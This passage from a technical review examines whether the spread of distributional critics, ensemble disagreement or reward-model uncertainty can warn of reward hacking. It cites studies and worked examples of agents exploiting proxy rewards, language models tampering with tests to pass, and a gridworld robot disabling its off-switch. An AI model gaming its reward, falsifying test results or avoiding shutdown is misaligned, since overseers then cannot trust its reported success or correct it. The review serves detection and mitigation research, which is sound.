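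An alarm could still go off at the door, before the agent opens it, but no earlier, which matters if the agent can't stop in time. EQN reduces this problem because each critic bootstraps from its own predictions. In the example, the critics would predict 0 and 36 one step before the door, so they would already disagree there.

Zanger and colleagues keep the shared target and train a separate network to pass the uncertainty back to earlier states. This network learns the discounted sum of disagreement over future steps, as if disagreement were a reward. The distance between the critics is 40 at the door, so the network should learn 0 + 0.9 × 40 = 36 one step earlier. On Deep Sea, this worked better than training the critics independently and using their disagreement directly. The drawback for an operator is that an alarm based on the sum can also go off in a familiar state because of something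 unfamiliar further ahead.

### Changes that the networks ignore

Even a varied ensemble will miss a change if none of its members uses the relevant evidence. Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested this in *Nothing to Disagree About* with three networks that predict what a robot will observe next, rather than its return. The simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block across a floor. When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual level, but disagreement between the networks fell to 0.77 times its usual level. An alarm set to flag 5% of normal runs flagged only 2% of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement by 13%.

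The networks received three recent frames, which showed the block sliding. But removing all motion from the earlier frames changed their prediction errors by only a few per cent. The floor had the same friction throughout training, and the current frame and action were nearly enough to predict the next frame, so using the block's motion would have improved the networks' predictions very little. Khan and Šiljak therefore don't expect a more diverse ensemble to solve the problem, since its members would still not use that motion.

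Disagreement was informative under familiar conditions, with an AUROC of 0.80 for identifying the quarter of one-step-ahead predictions with the largest errors. On the slippery floor, the gap between the prediction and what the robot observed roughly doubled, so that signal did detect the change. The experiment covers one task, and its networks were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the published model they copied.

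The critics in an ensemble are also normally trained on the same reward. If that reward is flawed, they can all predict the proxy return accurately and agree, so uncertainty about the reward has to be estimated another way, such as with an ensemble of reward models.

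## What happens to the spread when an agent exploits a proxy reward

Because a distributional critic trains only on the proxy reward, changing only the true reward can't change its predictions.

In another version of the cleaning-robot example from Skalse and colleagues, changing the true value of one room determines whether the proxy can be hacked. The proxy now pays 1 for each of the three rooms. If the attic is really worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, the proxy is unhackable, because cleaning more rooms is always worth more. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, although the attic and bedroom together are worth only 2.5. The robot receives the same proxy rewards in both cases, so its critic would learn the same return distributions, even though the proxy can be exploited only in the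 second case.

### Why the proxy return cannot reveal an exploit

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove a general version of this point. In their setting, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and the agent observes a possibly corrupted version of it. For any such task, they construct a second task with the same dynamics, in which the true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observed reward stays the same. Whatever the agent does, both tasks produce the same histories of states, actions and observed rewards with the same probabilities, so the agent cannot tell which task it is in. But its true rewards over 100 steps add up to 100 across the two tasks, so an agent that earns 90 in one earns 10 in the other.

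The construction also applies to alarms. An alarm based on the critic's predictions depends only on the agent's experience and the random numbers used in training, so it goes off equally often in a task and in its mirror. If it catches an exploit 90% of the time in one task, it gives a false alarm 90% of the time in the other, where the same behaviour is what the designers wanted. This is true of alarms based on the variance, the CVaR, the number of peaks or any other statistic of the distribution, and of alarms based on disagreement between critics that all learn from the proxy.

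Everitt and colleagues don't find their theorem surprising, because it allows every possible corruption and so leaves no connection between observed and true reward. To get further, we have to assume something about that connection, such as that the designers have made certain states safe from corruption. An alarm based on the spread also relies on an assumption, that the spread tends to be unusual for the exploits agents find. That may be true for some kinds of task, but it has to be checked by measurement.

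Spread may not reveal an exploit, because it reflects variability and an exploit is a systematic error. Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, describe a method for correcting variable errors. It learns the distribution of observed rewards for each transition and shifts each reward towards the most likely range. It had the best return, or came within 5% of it, in 44 of 48 test settings, compared with 11 for the best competing method. But if a loop in a boat-racing game gives the same inflated reward every time, the inflated reward is also the most likely one, so the method would not correct it.

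### Exploits can lower or raise the spread

Suppose a boat can enter a race, which it wins with probability 0.8, for a prize worth 100 points when discounted to the start. It could instead circle in a lagoon and collect 1 point per step forever, which is worth 100 with γ = 0.99. It could also trigger a scoring glitch that pays 1,000 with probability 0.12. The table compares these invented options with two improvements the designers would welcome.

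| Behaviour | Wanted? | Mean proxy return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race: 100 with probability 0.8 | Yes | 80 | 40 |
| Same race after practice: 100 with probability 0.95 | Yes | 95 | 22 |
| Loop: 1 per step forever | No | 100 | 0 |
| Harder race: 400 with probability 0.3 | Yes | 120 | 183 |
| Glitch: 1,000 with probability 0.12 | No | 120 | 325 |

An agent would switch to any of the four alternatives because each has a higher mean than the original race. The spread falls both when the boat finds the loop and when it gets better at racing, and rises both when it finds the glitch and when it enters the harder race. If the glitch yielded 400 with probability 0.3, it would have the same return distribution as the harder race.

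An alarm for low spread would therefore miss the glitch, and one for high spread would miss the loop. The interquartile range is zero for both exploits and for the original race, so an alarm based on it would miss both exploits and go off only for the harder race.

Many reported exploits resemble the loop. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents to fly a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, with a proxy that rewarded staying alive and not shooting. Some agents exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game kept running. A plane that doesn't move can't crash, so the return probably varied less than in normal flight. They also cite an agent that learned to hit the ball back and forth in Pong instead of winning the point.

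In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) describe a task in which the unwanted behaviour removes the randomness in the return. A robot crosses a warehouse to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. On the way, it has a 50% chance of being switched off, in which case it keeps losing points until the episode ends after 100 steps. It can avoid this by taking a detour to press a button that disables the off-switch. If the direct route takes 7 steps and the detour takes 13, the direct route returns either 43 or −100, with a standard deviation of 71.5. The detour always returns 37, and a cautious operator might take its zero spread as a sign of safety.

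In another of these gridworlds, the exploit has no effect on the return distribution. A boat moves around a ring of eight squares, with corners and arrow tiles alternating. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) gives a reward of −1 for every step and an additional 3 for entering an arrow tile clockwise. A boat that starts at a corner and drives laps receives +2, −1, +2, −1 and so on. It receives the same rewards for moving back and forth between that corner and the first arrow tile, which makes no progress around the track. Both behaviours earn 50 points in 100 steps, with no variation, so a perfect critic would predict the same distribution for both.

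Agents trained on this proxy discover the exploit by themselves. Leike and colleagues tested two agents on their gridworlds, including Rainbow, which in its standard form has a C51-style critic. Both agents learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden score wherever it differed from the reward. The evaluation compared rewards with hidden scores and did not examine predicted distributions.

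### From discovery to routine

The spread may also change as the agent practises an exploit. When a boat first enters the lagoon, its critic has little data about it. *Exploration with Multi-Sample Target Values for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that errors in bootstrapped targets lead distributional critics to capture some model uncertainty, especially early in training. The spread could therefore rise at first because the lagoon is unfamiliar, but it could rise just as much when the boat first takes a legitimate shortcut.

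*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) uses a different signal at this stage, the difference between the observed proxy reward and the reward predicted by the agent's reward model. When the difference is large enough, the program trains two copies of the agent for a while, one with the new experience and one without it. It then scores both policies with the agent's current reward model and critic, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score.

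Across four gridworlds and three simulated robots, this method did about as well as training on the true reward. When the program rejected every experience with a surprising reward, it also discarded useful information, and the agent didn't reach the best performance. The method depends on initial data that contain no hacking, which supply the extra information the theorem requires. In one gridworld, 300 steps of training on such data prevented hacking in every run, but without those steps the method did no better than an ordinary agent.

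The timing of the check also mattered, since a version that compared the policy before and after each single update didn't reliably prevent hacking. Opryshko and colleagues explain that the policy changes only once the critic assigns the new behaviour a higher value, and by then both the critic and the reward model score it above the old behaviour. An alarm based on the spread of the critic's predicted returns may have the same problem, because the critic learns the distribution of the exploit's returns only by training on them.

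As the agent starts to use the exploit, its policy may mix old and new behaviour. Suppose the intended behaviour always returns 50, the exploit always returns 150, and the agent chooses the exploit with probability q. Before the choice, the correct return distribution has two peaks, and its standard deviation is 100√(q(1 − q)). This rises from 0 at q = 0 to 30 at q = 0.1 and 50 at q = 0.5, then falls back to 0 as q approaches 1. An alarm based on the spread could detect the transition, but a legitimate improvement from 50 to 150 would trigger it in the same way.

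The rise is not guaranteed either. If the boat switches gradually from the original race to the loop, the standard deviation falls steadily from 40 to 0, passing 30 when the boat chooses each half the time. The loop always returns 100, the same as winning the race, so mixing the two adds no new peak to the distribution. It also matters where the spread is measured. Once the agent has chosen an action, the critic predicts the distribution for that action alone, so a mixture of the two behaviours appears only in the predictions for earlier steps.

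The transition could also be brief or absent. Pan and colleagues found sudden changes in behaviour ("phase transitions") for four of their nine proxies. These changes appeared between smaller and larger networks, not necessarily during one training run. An operator who trained only the largest network might therefore never see a long period without exploitation to use as a baseline.

Once the agent uses the exploit routinely, model uncertainty should be low, and the correct spread is the spread of the exploit's proxy return, which is zero for the loop. Training errors like those Prasad found may make the learned spread larger, but such errors also occur in ordinary play.

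The initial data don't help if the exploit already earns reward in them. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of the original boat-racing game, where their method would not reject policies that collect boosts endlessly if the reward model has learned that boosts are valuable.

### Language models with a pass/fail reward

In the most common form of reinforcement learning for language models, the spread of returns often contains no information beyond the mean. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). The state and action fully determine the next state. The reward typically arrives only at the end, and the discount factor is commonly 1. All later randomness therefore comes from the model's choice of tokens.

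Suppose the final reward is 1 if the answer passes a check and 0 if it fails. At any point in the answer, the return is 1 with some probability p and 0 otherwise, so its mean is p. The average squared return is also p, because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0. The variance is the average squared return minus the squared mean:

Var = p − p² = p(1 − p)

| Probability of passing | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
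| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The spread is a strictly worse signal than the mean. An operator who knows the mean can calculate the spread exactly, but a standard deviation of 0.30 could mean that the model almost always passes or almost always fails.

For example, a model might pass 10% of a set of programming tasks honestly, then learn to tamper with the tests. When tampering raises its pass rate to 50%, the standard deviation rises from 0.30 to 0.50. When tampering always works, the standard deviation falls to zero. A model that gradually learned to solve the tasks properly would produce the same sequence of standard deviations.

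The formula no longer holds if the reward has other components. For tasks that involve tools, *Start Classifying* (2026) adds a bonus that depends on the number of turns, so the spread also reflects variation in that number. Scores from a reward model can also take many values, so two answers with the same expected score can have different spreads. But an exploit that reliably gets a high score still has a spread close to zero.

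Limiting the size of the reward also limits the spread. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proves that if every reward is between −1 and 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². The paper uses this bound to argue that critic training stays stable, as part of an effort to reduce reward hacking rather than detect it. If the only reward comes at the end and is in that range, the standard deviation can't exceed 1. Limiting rewards would therefore weaken the warning from an exploit that occasionally gets a huge reward, and it wouldn't make an exploit that consistently gets a high reward easier to detect.

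Yang and colleagues found that methods without a critic dominate current practice, so there is often no return distribution to inspect. One of these methods, GRPO, generates a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. An operator can estimate p directly by counting how many answers in the group pass.

### Distributional critics for language models

Some recent work does give language models distributional critics, but to improve training. Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *DVPO*, use three output heads that each predict 200 quantiles of the return at every token. The program averages the heads and uses only the mean of the resulting advantage to update the policy. (The advantage measures how much better an action turned out than expected.)

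The spread in DVPO would be awkward to use as a warning because the training objective is designed to change it. The objective penalises the critic if the low end of its distribution is wider than the target's, or if the high end is narrower. Another penalty pushes the three heads to agree, so disagreement between them would also be a weaker warning.

The tests used the Qwen3-8B model and rewards with many errors. In the mathematics and science tasks, the "correct" answer was the majority vote among five answers from the original model. After training on mathematics, DVPO averaged 39.7% across seven benchmarks, compared with 34.7% for PPO, a standard method whose critic predicts only the mean. After training on science, the averages were 39.6% for DVPO and 37.3% for PPO. These results measure accuracy, not whether the predicted spread was correct.

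Majority voting also shows how a critic could predict a narrow spread of returns even when the reward is bad. If the original model usually makes the same mistake on a question, the vote rewards that mistake. A model that makes the mistake every time always gets the reward, so the correct spread of its proxy return is zero. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that misspecified supervision can still harm performance.

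*DFPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, introduced a critic that gradually transforms random noise into 50 sample returns. The group trained models on dialogue with an error-prone reward model and used another language model, GPT-4o, to help evaluate the results. The original model scored 86.3%. After 1,000 training steps, the model trained with PPO scored 61.6% and the one trained with DFPO scored 87.3%.

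PPO's collapse may be a case of reward over-optimisation, although the paper attributes it to noise in the reward. We can't check whether the spread gave an early warning, because the PPO agent had an ordinary critic, which produces no spread. DFPO does calculate how sensitive its predicted returns are to the starting noise, but it uses this to weight training examples rather than to warn an operator.

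*Start Classifying* comes closest to testing whether a language-model critic's predictions are correct. Its critic divides the possible returns into 101 intervals and predicts a probability for each, but the policy update uses only the mean. Early in the example mathematics answers, the critic assigns probability to returns near both 0 and 1. Later, it assigns most of the probability to returns near 1 for the correct answer and near 0 for the incorrect one.

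To check the predicted means, the researchers generated 256 continuations from each of many partial answers and counted how many succeeded. The categorical critic's squared-error score was 19.4% lower than an ordinary critic's. Among partial answers that were more likely to fail than succeed, the error fell from 0.296 to 0.121. Because the reward was pass/fail, its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the mean, so a more accurate mean also gives a more accurate variance.

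However, p is the probability of passing the check, not of giving a good answer. If a model has found a trick that always passes, a critic that predicts 1 with certainty is perfectly calibrated, so better calibration would make the critic more confident about the trick.

None of these three papers tests whether the return distribution can warn of reward hacking. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) connects PPO's critic with confidence estimates for numerical predictions by language models, but confidence in a prediction doesn't show whether the reward is right.

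### Tests with known misspecified rewards

Testing an alarm for reward hacking requires tasks in which researchers know the true reward but withhold it from the agent. Pan and colleagues built nine such tasks in four environments: traffic control, a simulated COVID epidemic, Riverraid and blood glucose control. Some proxy rewards gave the right goals the wrong weights. Others replaced a goal with a related one, such as average speed in place of commute time, or measured a goal in only part of the environment. In five of the nine tasks, the true reward fell as the agents' networks became larger.

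They then set a detection task called Polynomaly. The detector receives a trusted policy that humans have verified as acceptable but not optimal, and must decide whether other policies are acceptable or problematic. One of the researchers labelled the policies by their true reward and left out the ambiguous ones.

The detectors run the unknown policy and repeatedly compare its action probabilities with the trusted policy's in the same state. The table shows the AUROC for two scores, the average difference during a run and the range between the smallest and largest differences. Both use the Hellinger distance to measure the differences.

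| Task | Acceptable policies | Problematic policies | AUROC, average | AUROC, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 3 | 7 | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 7 | 9 | 0.746 | 0.571 |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of commute time | 16 | 7 | 0.554 | 0.714 |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 3 | 9 | 0.889 | 0.741 |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 7 | 6 | 0.595 | 0.881 |

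No detector worked well on every task, and the samples are tiny. The first row has only 21 pairs of acceptable and problematic policies, so reversing the order of one pair changes the AUROC by almost 0.05. The detectors also use a trusted policy that a human has checked, which a critic lacks. Even with this reference, a large difference from the trusted policy could mean that the new policy is better.

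No direct test of the spread as a detector of reward hacking appears to have been published. Polynomaly's detectors don't use return distributions, and Opryshko and colleagues record true and proxy returns in their hacking experiments but don't test whether the spread detects hacking. The case against using the spread as a general alarm therefore rests on the theorem and the worked examples. Its usefulness in particular kinds of task has not been measured.

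### An experiment that would settle the question

An experiment would need to find out whether the exploits that agents discover in realistic tasks change the spread differently from legitimate improvements. It wouldn't need to test the theorem itself. The tasks should come from existing collections, since anyone who designs new exploits for the purpose can choose their spread. Pan and colleagues' environments would be a good start, along with the gridworlds and modified robots that Opryshko and colleagues used. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses several of the same gridworlds with language-model agents, so the experiment could later be extended to those agents.

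Researchers could train QR-DQN and C51 agents on each task with discrete actions, and comparable distributional agents on the robots, using at least ten random seeds. At regular intervals, they would freeze the policy and record the critic's predicted mean and spread in a fixed set of states and in the states the agent currently visits. They would also run the frozen policy many times to measure its true reward and the actual spread of its proxy return. This would show whether a change in the predicted spread came from the exploit or from an error in the critic.

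The comparison also needs runs in which the agent finds a new source of reward and the true reward keeps rising. One of Opryshko and colleagues' gridworlds has a suitable variant. In the original, the agent's real task is to push a box upwards, but it can earn a spurious 5 points by repeatedly pressing a cell in a way that moves the box down. In the variant, collecting the points doesn't interfere with the task. If an alarm goes off equally often in both versions, it is detecting the new reward rather than the hacking.

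The researchers should use one group of tasks to decide whether a rise or a fall in the spread counts as a warning, then test that rule on the others. Otherwise they could count both a fall for the loop and a rise for the glitch as successes after seeing the results. They should also compare checkpoints with similar predicted means and amounts of training, and measure the time between the warning and the drop in true reward.

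The spread would be useful if it distinguished hacking from legitimate improvement on the held-out tasks clearly better than the predicted mean. If it worked only when the agent first discovered the hack, a novelty detector would be a fairer comparison. The experiment should include the boat race on the ring of eight squares as a check, because laps and back-and-forth steps earn identical proxy rewards there. If the learned spread differed between the two behaviours, the cause would have to be an error in the critic or a difference in how much the agent had practised each one.

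## Measuring uncertainty about the reward itself

A critic is trained as if the proxy reward were correct, so another approach is to measure uncertainty about the reward directly. The reward model predicts a probability distribution over the reward each output deserves, rather than a single score. A wide distribution signals uncertainty about the proxy.

This approach needs a learned reward. Copies of a hand-written proxy, such as average speed in the traffic simulator, all give the same number, so there is no spread to measure. Most of the research is therefore on language models, whose reward models learn from a limited number of human or AI judgements.

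### From comparisons to scores

A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label showing which one an annotator preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the widely used Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring answer 1 depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

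A response that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a 3-point lead raises that to 95%. Scores of 101 and 100 give the same 73% as scores of 2 and 1, so the comparisons determine only the differences between scores.

This matters when comparing several reward models. If one model scores two answers at 2 and 1, and another scores them at 12 and 11, they agree completely about the preference, but their scores for each answer differ by 10 points. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, deal with this by adding a small penalty in training that pulls the sum of the scores for each pair of answers towards zero.

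The labels also discard how confident the annotators were. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out that a 51% preference and a 99% preference produce the same label. They suggest keeping the annotators' confidence and training on it.

### Three quantities called reward variance

"Reward variance" can mean the width of the predicted distribution for one output, disagreement between annotators, or the variation in scores across a policy's outputs.

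The width for one output shows how uncertain the score is for a fixed answer to a fixed prompt, and more data can often reduce this uncertainty. Annotator disagreement is more like outcome uncertainty, because it can remain after any number of ratings if people want different things.

Variation across outputs is how much the scores differ between a language model's answers to the same prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when this variation is low, even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly. The minimum time to gain a given amount of reward scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so it is ten times longer when the variance is a thousand times smaller. High variation across outputs is therefore desirable, unlike a high width for one output, which calls for caution.

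Suppose a language model gives answer A or answer B with equal probability. Three reward models all score A at 2, but they score B at 4, 6 and 8. The variance between the models is 0 for A and 8/3 for B. Their average scores are 2 for A and 6 for B, so the variance of the average score across the two answers is 4. If all three models scored B at 6, the variance between them would fall to 0, but the variance across answers would still be 4.

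Without discounting, a perfect distributional critic would predict this last quantity at the start of an answer, so the spread it predicts can't show whether the scores are right.

### Predicting a width for one output

The simplest method is to train an ensemble of reward models and take the variance of their scores. A Bayesian last layer needs less compute. The final layer of a reward model computes the score as a weighted sum of features φ that the rest of the network extracts from the answer. The Bayesian version replaces the single set of weights with a Gaussian distribution over weights, with mean m and covariance matrix Σ, so the score has mean mᵀφ and variance φᵀΣφ.

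Suppose two features have independent weights. The first feature is common in the training data, so its weight has a variance of 0.01. The second is rare, and its weight has a variance of 1. An answer with features (3, 0) then has a score variance of 0.09, and one with features (0, 3) has a score variance of 9. But the features are fixed, so if the network extracts the same features from a hacked answer and a good one, both get the same score and the same variance.

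Quantile reward models use a training rule like QR-DQN's. Hahami and colleagues cite a version by Dorka (2024), which can represent reward distributions with several peaks and trains the policy on the lower quantiles. Such a model could show that half of the annotators love an answer and half hate it. However, quantile regression learns the variation in its targets, so the width of the predicted distribution would mainly reflect annotator disagreement rather than a lack of data.

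Probabilistic preference models extend the Bradley–Terry formula by giving each answer a distribution of rewards. Comparisons alone don't fully determine these distributions, since a 60% preference for one answer could come from a small gap between two narrow distributions or a larger gap between two wide ones. The predicted widths therefore depend partly on the model's assumptions.

### Lowering the reward when the width is large

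Language-model training usually maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Hahami and colleagues replace the reward model's score with an effective reward:

r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

The average E is over the predicted reward distribution for one output, and the exponential gives the lowest rewards the most weight. The formula comes from imagining an adversary who can swap the predicted distribution for a less favourable one, but must pay β times the KL divergence between the two. The effective reward is the lowest total of average reward and payment that the adversary can achieve. For a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it is exactly

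r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β)

The penalty can reverse a ranking. Suppose answer A has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while answer B has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. With β = 1, the effective rewards are 3 − 0.125 = 2.875 for A and 4 − 2 = 2 for B, so A ranks higher despite its lower mean. With β = 4, they are about 2.97 and 3.5, so B ranks higher. The ranking changes at β = 1.875.

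The formula covers three rules that Coste, Anwar and colleagues proposed for ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). The effective reward approaches the average score when β is very large and the lowest score when β is very small. The third rule, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, is the Gaussian case. To compare the rules, suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer at 4 and the other two score it at −1. The average is 3 and the variance is 4.

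| β | Effective reward, exact | Effective reward, Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.78 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −5.00 |

With β = 0.25, the Gaussian formula gives a reward far below every member's score. Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend it as the default for small ensembles, which have too few members to estimate the distribution's shape. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical error of 71%.

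Their paper is purely theoretical, and its mathematics doesn't determine whether uncertainty should be penalised. It also includes a Bayesian derivation that leads to +β log E[exp(r/β)], or μ + σ²/(2β) when r is Gaussian, which gives uncertain outputs a bonus. The minus sign in the penalty reflects a decision to guard against reward hacking. The paper uses the same β for the adversary and for the policy's KL penalty only for simplicity.

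### What ensembles have achieved

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score rose and then fell as optimisation continued, a pattern that became a standard problem for researchers. Coste and colleagues also used simulated labels, and found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation.

Eisenstein and colleagues moved to human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. These models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons from the training distribution. But when scoring 16 new answers to the same prompt, two models with different pretraining seeds ranked different answers first more than half the time on the summarisation and dialogue tasks.

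The researchers compared ensembles of five reward models, using a larger reward model as the judge. In one summarisation test, a program drew several summaries and kept the one with the highest score. With a single reward model, the chosen summary beat the original policy's summary 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of an ensemble raised this to 87.3% when its models shared pretraining, and to 90% when they were pretrained separately.

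Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point. In some runs, the larger reward model's score fell while the training objective kept improving. This was most common with single reward models and rarest with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. Evaluation with PaLM 2, which hadn't been trained on the preference data, showed more reward hacking than evaluation with the larger reward model. A judge that shares training data with the reward models can therefore miss some of their errors.

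Disagreement between the reward models increased during training, especially when the KL penalty was weak. An alarm based on disagreement would need this pattern, but Eisenstein and colleagues used ensembles to train policies, not to raise alarms. Their results also support averaging the models' rewards more than penalising disagreement. Averaging usually performed best or close to it, and more cautious rules did slightly better only with the smaller models on summarisation.

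*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) found similar results when using five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. At least one answer was correct for about 37% of the problems, but choosing by the judges' average score selected a correct one for only 10%. Ranking answers by the lowest score any judge gave them, or by a variance-penalised average, gave 10.8%, which was not a clear improvement. Averaging all five judges was, however, 2.8 percentage points better than using one.

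### Discounting uncertain rewards in a grid world

The largest reported reduction in reward hacking comes from a much simpler setting. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trained agents to cross a 10-by-10 grid to a goal worth 10 points. Three trap cells gave 4 points of proxy reward per visit but lowered a hidden true score. The method, UARD, combines disagreement between five value estimates with disagreement between three synthetic annotators. With the paper's settings, it scores each action as

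J = μ / (1 + σₘ + σₕ)

where μ is the average value estimate, σₘ is the standard deviation between the estimates, and σₕ is the standard deviation between the annotators' ratings. The formula lowers the score of an uncertain action only if μ is positive. If μ is −4 and the two standard deviations add up to 1, the score rises to −2, so uncertainty makes a bad action look better.

Over the last 100 episodes, an ordinary DQN agent visited the traps 4,289.5 times on average, compared with 274 for the UARD agent. The paper reports this as a 93.6% reduction in "reward hacking incidents". Three agents that were more cautious but didn't measure reward uncertainty did no better than DQN.

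The UARD agent avoided the traps but did not complete the task. Its 274 visits were worth about 11 points per episode, and the step penalty could subtract at most 8, so its average proxy reward of 1.23 was too low to include the 10 points for reaching the goal. In a separate comparison with ordinary Q-learning, UARD's true return was higher but still negative (−4.0 versus −19.8).

Singha states openly that the method assumes the expected gap between proxy and true reward is at most some increasing function of the two uncertainties. If this function is small when both uncertainties are small, the assumption rules out large errors when the networks and annotators all agree.

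The simulation also makes the annotators disagree more at the traps. One synthetic annotator's ratings have noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so typical disagreement among the three annotators is about 0.61 at the traps and 0.22 elsewhere. The annotator signal partly marks the traps for the agent, whereas real annotators might all be fooled in the same way. When Singha removed this signal and kept the discount for disagreement between value estimates, the agent made 4 trap visits, compared with 16.2 for the baseline and about zero for the full method. The reduction in trap visits therefore doesn't depend entirely on the annotators' noise, but the traps were still placed by hand.

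### Errors that every member shares

Like an ensemble of critics, an ensemble of reward models can't detect an error that all its members make. Write the score from member j as

sⱼ = q + c + uⱼ

where q is the true quality of the output, c is the error that all members share, and uⱼ is the member's own error. Because q and c are the same for every member, they cancel when we calculate the variance across members. Only the individual errors remain. The table shows four invented cases with three members each.

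| Case | True quality | Shared error | Individual errors | Scores | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak answer, fair scores | 2 | 0 | −1, 0, 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2/3 |
| Weak answer, overrated | 2 | 3 | −1, 0, 1 | 4, 5, 6 | 2/3 |
| Strong answer, fair scores | 5 | 0 | −1, 0, 1 | 4, 5, 6 | 2/3 |
| Weak answer, overrated unanimously | 2 | 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 5, 5, 5 | 0 |

The overrated weak answer and the fairly scored strong answer have identical scores, so no statistic of the scores can distinguish them. Afrin and Shihab prove the general result by showing that any amount can be moved from the shared error to the true quality without changing any score. Their result is the reward-model counterpart of Everitt and colleagues' mirror-image tasks.

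A penalty for width can even leave the hack with a higher reward than a better answer. With β = 1, the Gaussian formula gives the unanimously overrated answer an effective reward of 5 and the fairly scored strong answer 4.67.

Eisenstein and colleagues found several hacks of this kind in real training runs. In the dialogue task, lists made up about 8% of answers in the preference data but roughly 50% of the model's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much text from the original post. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error. The ensemble didn't prevent these changes because its members gave higher scores to outputs with these features.

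The researchers suggest that ensembles of reward models estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation can push the policy into a region where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Adding more reward models to an ensemble doesn't remove a bias they all share. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that as an ensemble of n independently trained reward models grows, the result of training a policy on their average score approaches the result of training it on their expected score, at a rate of 1/√n. The policy therefore still learns any shared bias in the expected score.

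Afrin and Shihab measure how much shared errors reduce the effective number of judges. For J judges whose errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, this number is J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ). In one of their tests with real reward models, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones.

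These estimates need an outside measure of quality, and errors in that measure can distort them. If a held-out judge's scores are treated as the truth, any noise in them looks like an error shared by all the other judges. The effective number of judges may therefore be higher than 1.5. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures with independent errors would remove this distortion, but such measures are hard to find. Two held-out judges from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

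### Looking for unusual outputs

A shared error may still be detectable if hacked outputs look different from ordinary ones. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, which extends their earlier reward model, InfoRM. InfoRM is trained to compress each answer into a short numerical code, keeping information that predicts human preferences and discarding the rest.

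The method collects codes for answers the language model gave before reinforcement learning, then measures how far the code for each later answer is from them. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the original codes vary in each direction. For example, a shift of 1 counts as half a standard deviation along an axis where the standard deviation is 2, but as ten along one where it is 0.1. A statistical test flags answers that are very unlikely under the original distribution, usually at a 1% threshold. The warning signal is the share of flagged answers, called the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability.

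In tests on four language models and fifteen data sets, hacked answers were consistently outliers. When an ordinary reward model supplied the reward, the share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. GPT-4 identified the hacked answers from a list of known patterns, such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition. The evidence therefore covers familiar kinds of hack, and the labels might miss new ones.

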